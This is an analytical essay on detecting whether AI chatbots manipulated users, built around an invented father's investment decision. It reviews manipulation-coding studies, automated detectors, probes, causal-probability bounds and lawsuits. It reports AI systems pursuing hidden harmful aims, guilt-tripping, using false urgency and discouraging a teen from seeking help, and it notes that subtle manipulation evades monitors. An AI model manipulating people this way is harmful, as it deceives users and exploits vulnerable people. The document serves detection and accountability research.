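Better interviewing won't necessarily help an observer detect manipulation. Some interviewers make lying harder by giving the speaker more to think about. Loconte and colleagues cite an accuracy of 71% for this approach, compared with 56% for standard interviews. The extra strain may expose someone struggling to keep an invented story consistent, but the father isn't inventing anything.

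Some manipulated people also lie. A man might hide how many evenings he spent talking to a chatbot because he is embarrassed, or tell his bank that a payment is for building work because a scammer told him to. An observer who notices the lie learns that the man is hiding something, which may be worth following up. But the lie doesn't prove that he was manipulated, since a man who got good advice from a chatbot might hide those evenings too.

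Manipulation might have outward signs of its own, such as sudden certainty or an unexplained hurry, but there is little evidence that observers can use them to detect it. Confidence doesn't look promising, because it didn't distinguish the analysts who always followed the AI agent from the others in Anthropic's trial.

Nisbett and Wilson's work suggests that observers may misjudge what influenced someone for the same reasons the person does. A father and daughter who share the same common-sense ideas about what changes people's minds may overlook the same cause.

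A direct test of observers would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign half of a group to talk to an AI that argued for a petrol tax and half to one that chatted about gardening, then film everyone explaining their views on the tax. Observers would watch the films and say whom the AI had persuaded. Some could also see each person's earlier views, which would show whether that information helps.

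The researchers could score the observers' answers against which AI each person had talked to and how far that person's ratings had moved. Neither would be perfect ground truth for any one person, and the test would measure how well observers detect persuasion, whether fair or unfair.

Until someone runs such a test, 54% is not an estimate of how well people detect manipulation. Strangers might do worse, because a manipulated person who is sincere has nothing to hide. A close relative might do better by noticing a new opinion, although people also change their opinions for good reasons.

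### Checking what people say

A person's manner is probably weak evidence of manipulation, as it is of lying. If observers learn little from the manner of someone who is hiding the truth, they have even less reason to rely on the manner of a manipulated person who is sincere.

Outside the laboratory, people seldom catch lies by watching the liar. Bond and DePaulo cite research in which people describing how they had discovered a lie rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. Discovery usually took days, weeks or months, and involved physical evidence or information from someone else. These accounts cover only lies people eventually discovered, so they don't show how many lies people miss when they check such evidence.

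Levine likewise argues that people detect lies much better when they can check facts, consider motives and use what they already know about the situation. In his view, careful thought helps only if the statement contains something to check.

The daughter can check several parts of her father's account. Suppose he says he had settled on a riskier fund before he opened the chat. She can't tell from his face whether he remembers this correctly. If his first message to the chatbot asked how to protect his savings from any loss, he is probably misremembering, and she can point this out without accusing him of lying. If he emailed his former colleague a month earlier to ask which robotics fund to buy, his account is more credible.

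Motives are also worth checking, mainly those of the chatbot's owner rather than the father's. Someone judging a possible liar asks what the speaker would gain from the lie, and the daughter likewise needs to find out what the owner stood to gain from the advice, such as a commission on the fund.

A manager can compare a reviewer's approval with any notes the reviewer made before seeing the AI's recommendation. The manager can also ask a second person to examine the same code or payment without seeing that recommendation. The second review shows whether the work deserved approval, which is often what the employer most needs to know, without anyone having to guess the first reviewer's state of mind.

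A clinician has fewer records but can, with the patient's permission, ask relatives when they first heard the patient express the new belief. Their memories may be wrong too, so a dated message is better evidence. An investigator should collect such messages before interviewing anyone, because people may delete them and because they allow more specific questions. The chat log is especially valuable because it records what both the AI and the person said.

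## Reading the conversation for signs of manipulation

The father's chat log is the best record of what the chatbot told him. His daughter believes she sees manipulation in it, but she read it after the fund had lost a quarter of its value, when enthusiasm about robotics can easily look sinister. Researchers try to avoid this problem by coding conversations: several people independently apply the same written definitions of manipulation. A language model can then apply the definitions to far more conversations than people could read.

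### Coding a transcript

*ChatbotManip* (Contro, Deol and colleagues, 2025) begins by defining seven manipulation tactics taken from Noggle's survey of the philosophical debate. Guilt-tripping, for example, means making someone feel guilty for not wanting to comply. Fear enhancement means drawing attention to something the person fears about not complying, and intensifying that fear.

The researchers also decide whether coders will label each reply or the whole conversation. At least two coders then label the same material separately, and the researchers measure how often they agree. If agreement is good enough, the researchers give a language model the same definitions and score its labels against the coders'.

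Suppose the father tells the chatbot he would rather wait until spring to move any money. Here is an invented reply, with the labels two coders might give each sentence.

| Sentence in the reply | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| "Most people your age have already moved some of their savings." | Peer pressure | No tactic |
| "Every month you wait makes it harder to catch up." | Fear enhancement | No tactic |
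| "You said you regretted starting late, so don't let your family down again." | Guilt-tripping | Guilt-tripping |

The coders could settle their disagreement about the opening sentence by rereading the definition. Contro and colleagues define peer pressure as suggesting that the person's friends or peers will think less of them for refusing, and the opening sentence only describes what other people have done. Rereading the definition of fear enhancement won't settle their disagreement about the warning about waiting, because whether it is exaggerated depends on the father's pension and spending, which a coder with only the log may not know.

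Coders agree some of the time by luck, so researchers usually report a coefficient, such as kappa or alpha, that allows for this:

Coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), two trained coders labeled the manipulation tactic in 98 turns of conversation and chose the same label 55% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, so researchers use a coefficient that is 0 when coders agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. With chance agreement of about 15%, the coefficient here is (0.55 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15), or 0.47, which researchers usually call moderate.

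Narrow definitions produce much better agreement. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) checked companion apps' replies to a user's goodbye for tactics such as ignoring the goodbye or playing on the fear of missing out. The agreement coefficient was between 0.91 and 1 for each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of these replies used at least one tactic, and the sixth app used none.

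In the study by Contro and colleagues, the coefficient for agreement between coders was 0.61 on whether a conversation was manipulative at all, but only 0.17 on "negging", which means making people feel bad about themselves and implying that complying would help. Coders can easily see that a chatbot ignored a goodbye, but they have to guess how a remark would affect someone's self-esteem. The figures are also low partly because most of the conversations were manipulative, which raises chance agreement and lowers the coefficient. A version of the coefficient designed for such lopsided data gave 0.80 for manipulation overall and 0.50 for negging.

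Coders can also agree and be wrong. If the chatbot invented the robotics fund's past returns, two coders who couldn't check them might both label the sentence harmless.

### Automated detectors

Much of the early work on automated detection used fiction. In *MentalManip*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) collected 4,000 dialogues from film scripts and had three students label each one for manipulation. The students' agreement coefficient was 0.60. GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, wrongly flagged 312 (35%) of 899 dialogues that all three students considered free of manipulation. It tended to mistake swearing and general hostility for manipulation. A smaller model, Llama-2-13B, flagged 879 of the 899.

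On a test set of manipulative and non-manipulative dialogues, GPT-4 Turbo caught 68% of the manipulative ones and classified 66% of all the dialogues correctly. It would have classified about 69% correctly by flagging every dialogue, because most of them were manipulative.

The same study shows how much the value of a flag depends on how common manipulation is in the text. In the test set, 79% of GPT-4 Turbo's flags were correct. The researchers had also used the model to search a large archive of ordinary film dialogue for candidates for their collection. Of the 1,378 flags they checked from that search, only 464 (34%) were correct, most likely because manipulation was much rarer in the archive.

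Film characters don't talk like chatbots, so Contro and colleagues had language models write 553 conversations between a chatbot and a user. The researchers instructed the chatbot to use a particular manipulative tactic, to be persuasive, or simply to be helpful. Human annotators found manipulation in 84% of the conversations with an assigned tactic, 75% of the persuasive ones and 10% of the helpful ones.

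Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best detector overall, caught 96% of the conversations that the annotators considered manipulative, and 87% of its flags were correct. Those figures look good partly because manipulation was common in the collection. If about two-thirds of the conversations were manipulative, as the mix of instructions implies, Gemini must have flagged roughly 30% of the non-manipulative ones. It was much worse at naming tactics. It caught 91% of fear enhancement cases, but fewer than half of its flags for that tactic were correct.

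*SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) uses 220 dialogues between real people from the reality show *Survivor*, whose contestants scheme against each other. Five students labelled the dialogues, with an agreement coefficient of 0.43. When asked directly which techniques a dialogue contained, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 27%. It then had to list what each person said and did, and note where words and actions conflicted, before looking for manipulation. With these extra steps, it raised fewer false alarms and its accuracy rose to 42%, but the share of techniques it found fell from 31% to 20%.

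These collections probably leave out the subtlest manipulation. Khanna and colleagues used a language model to pick out promising dialogues, and Wang and colleagues used key phrases and a classifier trained on dialogues that GPT-4 Turbo had flagged. Manipulation too subtle for those filters never entered the tests, so the detectors may miss a larger share of manipulation in real conversations than they did in the tests.

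Some monitors look for a harmful relationship instead of individual tactics. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could detect parasocial attachment, a one-sided emotional bond, while a conversation was still going on. Claude wrote 30 test conversations: ten in which the user formed such a bond, ten in which the chatbot only flattered the user, and ten with neither. After each message, the monitor judged the whole conversation up to that point five times.

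| Rule for raising an alarm | Attachment | Flattery only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five judgments positive | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three positive | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one positive | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Requiring all five judgments to agree gave a perfect score, but the test included only 20 harmless conversations, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 14%. Claude also wrote the conversations it later judged, and may have made the attachment more obvious than it is in real conversations. One invented user said in the first message that the chatbot was the only source they trusted. Even correctly detecting attachment wouldn't establish manipulation, since people can become attached to a chatbot that has done nothing to encourage it.

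A test from October 2026 was less encouraging. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) wanted to warn people about manipulative replies as they appeared. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with agreement coefficients from 0.35 to 0.49. When a language model labelled the replies, its labels barely matched theirs (0.01 to 0.11). The researchers abandoned the classifier and instead had the manipulative AI record which tactic it would use before writing each reply. That works in an experiment, but nobody outside the company that runs a chatbot can normally see such a plan. Smith and colleagues say that building a reliable detector that uses only the conversation is still an open problem.

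### Comparing the text with the change in belief

Those studies score a detector by whether it agrees with human readers. Shen and colleagues asked whether detectors can also estimate how much a conversation changed someone's mind. Their dataset, PUPPET, contains conversations with 1,035 people in the United States and Britain.

Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing. They then rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. After five to ten exchanges with GPT-4o about the question, they rated the statement again.

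The researchers randomly assigned participants to different versions of the AI. Some versions had a hidden harmful aim, such as steering people towards spending money or sharing personal data. Others had a hidden prosocial aim, such as protecting the person's wellbeing. The prompts for both kinds encouraged manipulative tactics. A third kind had no hidden aim. Each kind had a generic version and a version that tailored its replies to the participant's background, values and personality.

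The harmful aim roughly doubled the odds that a participant's rating would move towards the harmful belief. Across all the versions, ratings moved by an average of 15.7 points in either direction. Some of that movement would have occurred without any persuasion.

GPT-4o then scored every conversation using prompts from earlier detectors, including MentalManip. Only one of the nine scores, a 1-to-5 rating of how persuasive the AI had been overall, correlated significantly with the size of the belief shift. Its correlation was 0.137, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation in belief shift. The correlation for MentalManip's yes-or-no question was −0.022, and with so many conversations, the true value is unlikely to be higher than about 0.04.

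This was a hard test for the detectors. It counted a person who moved away from the AI's position the same as one who moved towards it, and no detector could predict a careless click. Fair arguments can also change beliefs, while the detectors were meant to detect manipulation. But taking direction into account lowered the best score's correlation to 0.095.

Shen and colleagues also asked four models to predict the shift directly. Each model read the conversation, the statement and the participant's first rating, then predicted the second rating. The table compares the models' predictions with those of a rule that always predicts no change.

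| Predictor | Correlation with actual shift | Average error (points) | Root-mean-square error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 | 21.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 | 21.3 |
| Always "no change" | none | 15.7 | about 22 |

GPT-4o's predictions have a correlation of 0.46 with how far people moved, which means they account for about a fifth of the differences between people (0.46² ≈ 0.21). Their root-mean-square error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, is 20 points. When GPT-4o predicts a 10-point rise, an actual fall of 10 points or rise of 30 would not be surprising.

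GPT-4o's average error was only slightly lower than that of always predicting no change, and two of the models had higher average errors than this baseline. These results are compatible with the models' positive correlations. Many participants hardly changed, so predicting no change was nearly right for them, while a model that predicted the right direction could still greatly overestimate the size of the change.

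Some of the correlation may come from the participant's first rating rather than the conversation, because ceiling effects and regression to the mean could let a model predict part of the change from that rating alone. Comparing the models with a prediction based only on the first rating would show how much reading the conversation adds. Giving the models the participant's demographic details and personality scores made little difference, though DeepSeek's predictions improved modestly.

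The best models available now are well ahead of all four and may do better, but noise in the ratings limits how much. If ratings in PUPPET were as noisy as those in the earlier petrol-tax example, even perfect predictions of how the conversation had affected each person would reach a correlation of only about 0.74.

### Why text and effect come apart

Effective steering can look harmless. The AI agent that swayed the analysts in Anthropic's trial argued honestly, so a coder looking for guilt-tripping, threats or false urgency would probably have found very little. Omissions are even harder to code, because the coder has to know what is missing. If the chatbot never mentioned that its owner earns a commission, a coder could not learn this from the father's log.

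The predictions in PUPPET fit this explanation. GPT-4o's predictions were most accurate when the AI had a harmful aim and used personal details, with a correlation of 0.54. When the AI used personal details for a prosocial aim, the four models' correlations were only 0.18 to 0.34. Shen and colleagues suggest that obvious persuasion is easier to predict, though each of these groups contained only about a sixth of the participants.

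Obvious tactics can also fail because people notice them. Smith and colleagues tested an early version of their manipulative AI on 12 people, many of whom noticed the manipulation unprompted, so the researchers made it subtler for the main experiment. In the studies by Akbulut and colleagues, appeals to guilt and fear were also associated with less change in opinion. A detector that counts tactics would score a clumsy chatbot higher than a skilful one, even if the skilful one changed more minds.

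The effect of a sentence also depends on who reads it. "Every month you wait makes it harder to catch up" might alarm a man who already worries about his pension and bore one who has plenty saved. What readers know about the speaker matters as well. In Smith and colleagues' main experiment, 488 people asked for advice from an AI with a hidden harmful aim. For about half of them, on-screen warnings named the AI's tactics and aims, starting after its third reply. Their beliefs shifted 78% less towards the AI's aim than those of people who saw no warnings. Both groups talked to the same manipulative AI, so a detector based only on its tactics would have predicted similar effects.

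Some of that 78% could be a demand effect. People who saw the warnings may also have replied differently, which would have changed what the AI wrote next. The experiment still shows that similar attempts can have very different effects.

### Following persuasion turn by turn

A single score for a whole conversation doesn't show when someone changed their mind. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) tried to find that moment using linear probes. As a language model reads text, it represents each word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability, such as the probability that a person has been persuaded. Training the probe means finding weights that give the right answer on labelled examples.

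The researchers trained their probes on about 100 invented conversations of each type, using activations from a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, as it processed the transcripts. Because the probes reuse numbers the model has already calculated, checking a conversation after every turn takes very little computation and is much faster than asking a language model a new question each time.

One test of the probe used conversations in which one person had tried to persuade another to give to charity. Records of who agreed to donate gave the researchers an unusually good way to check the probe's results. But most of the real attempts had succeeded, so the researchers had a language model write additional unsuccessful conversations. The probe best distinguished success from failure around turns 8 to 12 of about 20, when people typically announced their decision. In conversations written entirely by language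 models, it did best in the last turns, when the characters usually made up their minds.

The detector became less accurate toward the end of the human conversations because it counted politeness as agreement. In one conversation, its estimated probability of persuasion fell sharply when the person refused to donate, then rose again when the two speakers wished each other a nice day.

The probe therefore seems to detect the moment when people reveal a decision, which may come well after they made it. Someone who had always meant to donate would also say yes around the tenth turn, and the probe could not distinguish that person from someone the conversation had persuaded. The method also detects any persuasion, fair or unfair. Jaipersaud and colleagues trained another probe to recognise appeals to logic, emotion or credibility, but they had no firm standard to score it against, because GPT-4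 and a human annotator agreed on the type of appeal with a coefficient of only 0.33.

The daughter can use the same idea without a probe. She can look for the last message in which her father says he won't move the money and the first in which he says he will. Whatever changed his mind probably happened between the two, inside the chat or outside it.

### Using the log as evidence

A log is good evidence of attempted manipulation. If the chatbot told the father that the fund would close to new investors on Friday, and the fund had no such deadline, the log proves that it gave him false information, whether or not he believed it. The daughter can also check the fees and past returns it quoted against the fund's own documents. Checking such claims is more reliable than judging whether a sentence sounds manipulative.

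The order of the messages can rule out some explanations. If her father asked how to buy the robotics fund before the chatbot had mentioned it, the chatbot didn't introduce him to the idea. If he announced his decision on Monday, Tuesday's false deadline can't have caused it, though it may have hurried the transfer. His messages may also show whether he gradually adopted the chatbot's phrases and arguments.

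For questions that require judgment, she could ask two people to read the log separately, without telling them that the fund lost money. Mixing in other people's conversations about investing would show how often the readers see manipulation in ordinary advice. They should answer narrow questions, such as whether the chatbot mentioned a deadline or discouraged him from consulting anyone else, because readers are more likely to agree on those. A language model can help by picking out passages for them to read, as long as nobody concludes that a passage is manipulative just because the model picked it.

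The log also needs to be complete. A chatbot may use information from earlier conversations that the father has since deleted, and a persuasive sentence can look different beside the question that prompted it. Companies also usually give a chatbot written instructions that users don't see. An instruction to recommend the robotics fund would be much stronger evidence of a hidden aim than anything a coder could infer from the chatbot's tone. The company can look up those instructions, and in a lawsuit the daughter's lawyer could ask the court to make the company hand them over.

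## Tracing one person's change to the AI

The daughter can see in the chat log what the chatbot wrote and when her father's messages changed. To conclude that the chatbot changed his mind, she also needs to know what he would have done without it, which nobody could observe.

A comparison group shows only the average effect. Suppose 55 of 100 people choose a risky fund after talking to an AI, and 50 of 100 similar people choose it without talking to one. The AI raised the share by five percentage points. The experiment would give the same result whether the AI won over five people and put off none, or won over 50 and put off 45 others.

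### The probability of necessity

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, study the probability of necessity, which is the chance that an outcome would not have happened without a supposed cause, given that both happened. In our example, it is the share of the 55 people who would not have chosen the risky fund without the AI.

The table shows two ways in which 100 people could produce the same experimental result.

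| How people respond | AI puts nobody off | AI puts off as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the fund with or without the AI | 50 | 5 |
| Choose it only with the AI | 5 | 50 |
| Choose it only without the AI | 0 | 45 |
| Never choose it | 45 | 0 |

In both columns, 55 people choose the fund with the AI and 50 choose it without. The probability of necessity is 5 out of 55 (9%) in one column and 50 out of 55 (91%) in the other. If we know only the experiment's result, we can't narrow the probability further than this range.

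In general, let p be the share who make the choice with the AI and q the share who make it without. Then:

Lower limit = (p − q) / p, or zero if q is larger than p

Upper limit = the smaller of p and (1 − q), divided by p

A large effect narrows the range considerably. In Anthropic's coin-flip trial, analysts chose an option about 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when it favoured the other. The lower limit is (0.86 − 0.14) / 0.86, or 84%, and the upper limit is 100%. So analysts who followed the agent would have chosen differently in at least 84% of those cases if it had argued for the other side.

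The finance experiment run largely by Google DeepMind falls in between. About 65% of people switched funds after talking to the AI told to manipulate, and 35% after reading cards, so the probability of necessity is between 46% and 100%. A court couldn't determine from these figures whether the chat had more likely than not caused one person's switch.

Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required the outcome to be more than twice as common among people exposed to the cause as among people who were not. The lower limit passes 50% exactly when p is more than twice q, so the rule is sound if the two groups are otherwise alike. The rule is also cautious. In the finance experiment, the ratio is about 1.9, which fails the test even though the true probability could be as high as 100%. Failing the test means only that the group figures don't prove the case, so a defendant would be wrong to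 treat it as proof that the AI made no difference.

### What the limits assume

The calculation assumes that the two groups would have behaved alike if both had used the AI, or if neither had. Random assignment makes this true on average. It is usually false when people choose whether to consult a chatbot, since people who already want more risk may be the most likely to ask one about risky funds.

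The answer also depends on what "without the AI" means. Every analyst in the trial had an agent, so the 84% compares an agent that favours one option with an agent that favours the other. Suppose half of the analysts would have picked each option working alone. Replacing 14% with 50% in the formulas would then give a probability of necessity between 42% and 58%, so an analyst who followed the agent would have had roughly an even chance of reaching the same decision unaided.

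Both limits treat the percentages as exact, but the trial had only 50 analysts. Sampling error matters little for the four analytical decisions, where the effect was very large. For the final recommendation, the effect was 17 points and could have been due to chance, so the lower limit could be zero. The 84% is also an average over people and decisions. An analyst with firm views about crop yields may have been much harder to influence than one who had never thought about them.

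If we also assume that the AI never deters anyone from a choice they would otherwise have made, the range shrinks to a single number. The probability of necessity then equals the lower limit, which is 84% in the coin-flip trial and 9% in the invented example. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and epidemiologists call it "no prevention". It is reasonable for many poisons but doubtful for persuasion, because a pushy chatbot annoys some people into doing the opposite, and others misunderstand which choice it is arguing for.

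### Narrowing the range

Knowing more about the person can narrow these limits. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower limits from characteristics that researchers measured in the people they studied. Suppose the 55% and 50% come from a sample in which half the people have invested before. Among the novices, 70% choose the fund after talking to the AI and 30% choose it without the AI. Among the experienced investors, the figures are 40% and 70%. For a novice who chose the fund after talking to the AI, the probability of necessity is between 57% and 100%. For an experienced investor who did the same, it is between 0% and 75%.

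This works only if the study has enough people like the one in question. The daughter might want figures for 60-year-old men who regret saving too little, but a group that specific could contain only three participants. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) reports that knowing how some of the causes are related can also narrow the limits, though someone has to justify the assumed relationships.

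Another approach combines an experiment with records of what people do when they choose for themselves. Tian and Pearl illustrate it with an invented lawsuit over a painkiller. In the experiment, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it. From those figures alone, the drug might have caused as few as 12.5% of the deaths among the people who took it.

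Outside the experiment, 2 of the 1,000 people who chose the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who avoided it. According to the experiment, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken the drug. The 28 who avoided it and died account for all of those deaths, so the two who took it and died would have survived without it. The probability of necessity is therefore 100%.

The same reasoning could apply to chatbots. Suppose an experiment shows that 10% of savers move into a risky fund when they have no chatbot. Among 2,000 other savers, 120 of the 1,000 who use a chatbot move their money, and so do 150 of the 1,000 who don't. Without chatbots, 200 of the 2,000 would have moved. The 150 non-users who moved are among those 200, so at most 50 of the users would have moved anyway. At least 70 of the 120 users who moved (58%) therefore did so because of the chatbot, even though a simple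 comparison of users with non-users would suggest that chatbots make people more cautious.

Both examples work only if the experiment and the records cover the same kind of people. A company that runs a chatbot could ensure this by experimenting on a random sample of its own users, but outsiders would struggle to do so.

### Why the size of a shift says little

Looking for the people whose opinions moved furthest is a poor way to detect manipulation, because opinions move for many reasons. In the PUPPET conversations that Shen and colleagues collected, ratings rose by an average of 3.3 points out of 100, but the standard deviation of the changes was about 22 points and the median change was close to zero.

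Everyone in PUPPET talked to an AI, so we don't know how much of the 3.3 points came from the conversations. Suppose all of it did, and the AI moved everybody by the same amount. Suppose also that the changes in people who hadn't been influenced would have followed a bell curve with an average of zero and the same 22-point spread. If we picked one influenced and one uninfluenced person at random, the influenced one would show the larger rise only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

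A cut-off does no better. If we flagged everyone whose rating rose by at least 20 points, we would flag about 22% of the people the AI influenced and 18% of the others. With a higher cut-off, we would raise fewer false alarms but miss nearly everyone the AI influenced.

Tracing a person's change to the AI would be easier if the AI had strongly affected a few people and left the rest alone. If it had moved one person in ten by 33 points, the average would still be 3.3. Assuming that the remaining spread was noise, one of those people would then rank above an unaffected person about 88% of the time. We can't tell from the average which description is closer to the truth.

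Several earlier ratings from the same person would help more than a better cut-off. If the father had rated the robotics fund at 28, 33, 30 and 31 over four weeks and then at 60 after the chat, the change would clearly exceed his usual variation. His daughter would know that something had changed his opinion that week, but she would still have to find out what.

### Evidence about one person

Since neither group figures nor the size of the shift identifies the people affected, an individual case needs evidence about that individual.

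A dated record of the person's earlier view is the most useful starting point. An email from May in which the father calls robotics funds a gamble shows that he had not favoured them all year. In the coin-flip trial, the agent disagreed with some analysts after they had stated a position, and 60% of them switched. Herdagdelen and colleagues estimate that the agent's leaning raised switching by 53 percentage points. On those figures, at least 53 of every 60 switches (88%) would not have happened if the agent had agreed with the analyst.

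Such a record often doesn't exist. KIberblick reports that in 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, so there was no earlier view to compare with the final one. A record can also mislead. The father may have called the fund a gamble only because he was writing to a cautious sister, or he may have changed his mind in June, before he opened the chat.

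Timing is better evidence that a chatbot did not cause a change of mind than that it did. People tend to consult a chatbot when they are already reconsidering something, so their opinions would often change around that time anyway. The case against the chatbot is stronger if the father's enthusiasm rose after each session and faded between them, because his colleague's boasting probably did not follow the same schedule. A change of mind that surfaces weeks after the conversation that started it would not show this pattern.

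When the father repeats one of the chatbot's arguments, the strength of that evidence depends on how much more often people use the argument after hearing it from the AI than they would otherwise. Suppose 60% of people who heard from the chatbot that "robots will care for an ageing population" repeat it, as do 20% of people who chose the same fund without a chatbot. The father would then be three times as likely to repeat the argument if he had heard it from the AI, which makes the repetition helpful evidence but far from conclusive.

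Mistakes and odd details are much better markers. If the chatbot misstated the fund's annual fee as 0.37% and the father quotes 0.37%, he almost certainly got the number from the chat, or from someone who did. The daughter should also check who used a phrase first, because chatbots often repeat their users' words.

Even if a person's reasons match the chatbot's arguments perfectly, they may have made up their mind before hearing those arguments and used them later to justify the decision. A mismatch doesn't rule out the chatbot's influence either, since people can absorb a conclusion and forget the reasons for it.

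### Deciding again

Doctors who suspect that a drug caused a symptom may stop the drug to see whether the symptom goes away, and whether it returns if the patient takes the drug again. The nearest equivalent for a decision is to ask the person to make it again without the AI, using the original information.

However, a belief can outlast the conversations that produced it, unlike a drug, which leaves the body. If the father chooses the robotics fund again, he may have always preferred it, still believe the chatbot's arguments, or not want to admit a mistake. If he now chooses the safe fund, the most likely reason is that the robotics fund lost a quarter of its value.

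Repetition works much better when someone makes many similar decisions. An employer could hide the AI's recommendation from a reviewer on a random selection of payments, then compare the reviewer's decisions with and without it. Suppose the reviewer approves 95% of payments when the AI recommends approval and 70% of similar payments when the recommendation is hidden. The formulas give a probability of necessity between 26% and 32%, which means that about three in ten of that reviewer's approvals depended on seeing the recommendation. The employer would need hundreds of payments to estimate this precisely, and still wouldn't know which approvals those were. The reviewer might also take more care when the recommendation is missing.

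The employer could instead show the reviewer an AI that leans the other way, as the coin flip did. Someone who follows the AI whichever side it takes is probably relying on it heavily. This works less well for a single decision, because the person hears the second AI with the first one's arguments still in mind. If a man hears the case for the safe fund after the case for the risky one, a second change of mind shows that an AI can sway him now, but not that the first AI did.

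The AI's side of the conversation is easier to repeat. KIberblick reports that an agent with no assigned opinion chose the same five options in 91% of runs of the coin-flip task. The daughter, or an expert working for her, could send her father's opening question to the chatbot a hundred times. If it recommended the robotics fund 90 times, the advice was not peculiar to one conversation. The test would need the version of the chatbot that he used, with the same hidden instructions and memory of earlier chats, and the company may have replaced that version since.

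That 91% also makes the agent's influence harder for researchers to detect. If an ordinary agent pushes nearly everyone towards the same options, its users will mostly agree with each other, and comparing them won't reveal any influence. To see what the agent changed, researchers would have to compare its users with people who worked without it or with a different one.

### Ruling out other causes

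The last step is to list what else could have led the father to move the money, such as the colleague's boasting, the rise in share prices or a newspaper story about robots. The daughter can check whether her father read the story and when he last spoke to the colleague.

Nobody can be sure that such a list is complete. More basically, finding another cause doesn't rule out the chatbot. The colleague may have made the father curious enough to ask the chatbot, whose replies then gave him the confidence to act. If he would have left his savings alone had either been missing, then both were necessary, and it makes no sense to divide the responsibility into shares that add up to 100%.

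### How courts and clinicians judge undue influence

Judges dealt with this problem long before chatbots existed, in disputes over whether a relative, carer or adviser had obtained a gift, contract or will through what the law calls undue influence.

English courts can decide disputes over gifts and contracts without reconstructing the person's thoughts. The leading case is the House of Lords' decision in Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (2001). If someone trusted another person and then entered into a transaction that calls for an explanation, the court may infer undue influence unless the other side gives a satisfactory one. Evidence that the person took independent advice can help the other side, but it isn't always enough. Wills are harder to challenge because the challenger has to prove coercion. In Edwards v Edwards (2007), the judge required facts inconsistent with any other explanation.

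California's law on elder abuse defines undue influence as excessive persuasion that overcomes a person's free will and results in inequity. Courts must consider how vulnerable the person was, how much authority the influencer appeared to have, what tactics the influencer used, and whether the result was fair. An unfair result is not enough proof on its own, so the father's loss alone wouldn't prove undue influence under this law either.

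Three of these factors concern the circumstances before or during the decision, and they make influence more plausible without proving it. A man could be worried, use a chatbot that sounds like a pensions expert and face a false deadline, yet move his money because of his colleague's boasting. Under the English inference, the party that gained must provide an explanation despite this uncertainty. That party is also likely to hold the best evidence, such as a chatbot's hidden instructions. It is unclear whether a court would treat trust in a chatbot as trust in the company behind it.

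Clinicians who assess undue influence usually interview the person alone. They ask what the person understands about the decision, who else took part in it, and whether the person depends on any of them for care or company. They also compare the decision with the person's earlier wishes. *Developing an Undue Influence Screening Tool for Adult Protective Services* (2017), by Mary Joy Quinn and colleagues, describes how they turned California's four factors into a checklist for social workers. Peter Lichtenberg and colleagues developed a ten-question screening scale for older people's financial decisions and compared its scores with professionals' conclusions about the same people.

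Such tools make investigators less likely to forget a question, but their accuracy is harder to establish. There appear to be no published figures for the sensitivity and specificity of the Californian checklist, and agreement with professionals shows only that a scale reproduces their judgment, which may be wrong. Anyone adapting these tools to chatbots would also have to rewrite some of the questions, because a chatbot might isolate someone from their family just by being available at any hour, without having to keep visitors away as a carer would.

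### Chatbots in court and in the clinic

Several American lawsuits depend on whether a chatbot harmed a particular person. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Encouraged Suicidal Teen Not To Seek Help, Lawsuit Claims* describes their allegation that the chatbot urged him not to talk to adults about what he was going through.

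OpenAI replied that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). In its filing, the company cites messages in which he described having recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot, and says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

The messages about earlier years are the same kind of evidence as the father's email from May, except that here the defendant relies on them. They make it more likely that the user would have been in danger without ChatGPT. They don't show that he would have died when he did, because he had lived with those thoughts for years. The chatbot's advice to seek help is evidence about what it tried to do, and it has to be read alongside everything else the chatbot wrote to him.

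Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot* reports that, in a case against Google, the parents of a 13-year-old describe her as "once-healthy" before she used its Gemini model on a school laptop. A healthy past rules out a long-standing illness as the explanation, but many mental illnesses first appear in adolescence, so the timing alone is weak evidence that Gemini caused the change.

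The AI's effect may be hardest to isolate in the case of a Californian man with bipolar disorder. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports his claim that ChatGPT deepened delusions he had shared with it. Bipolar disorder can cause delusions, and they can worsen without any chatbot. But the illness may also have made the chatbot's replies dangerous to him, in which case the harm required both. The law doesn't generally require a defendant's conduct to be the only cause of an injury, and a defendant can be liable for harming someone who was unusually vulnerable.

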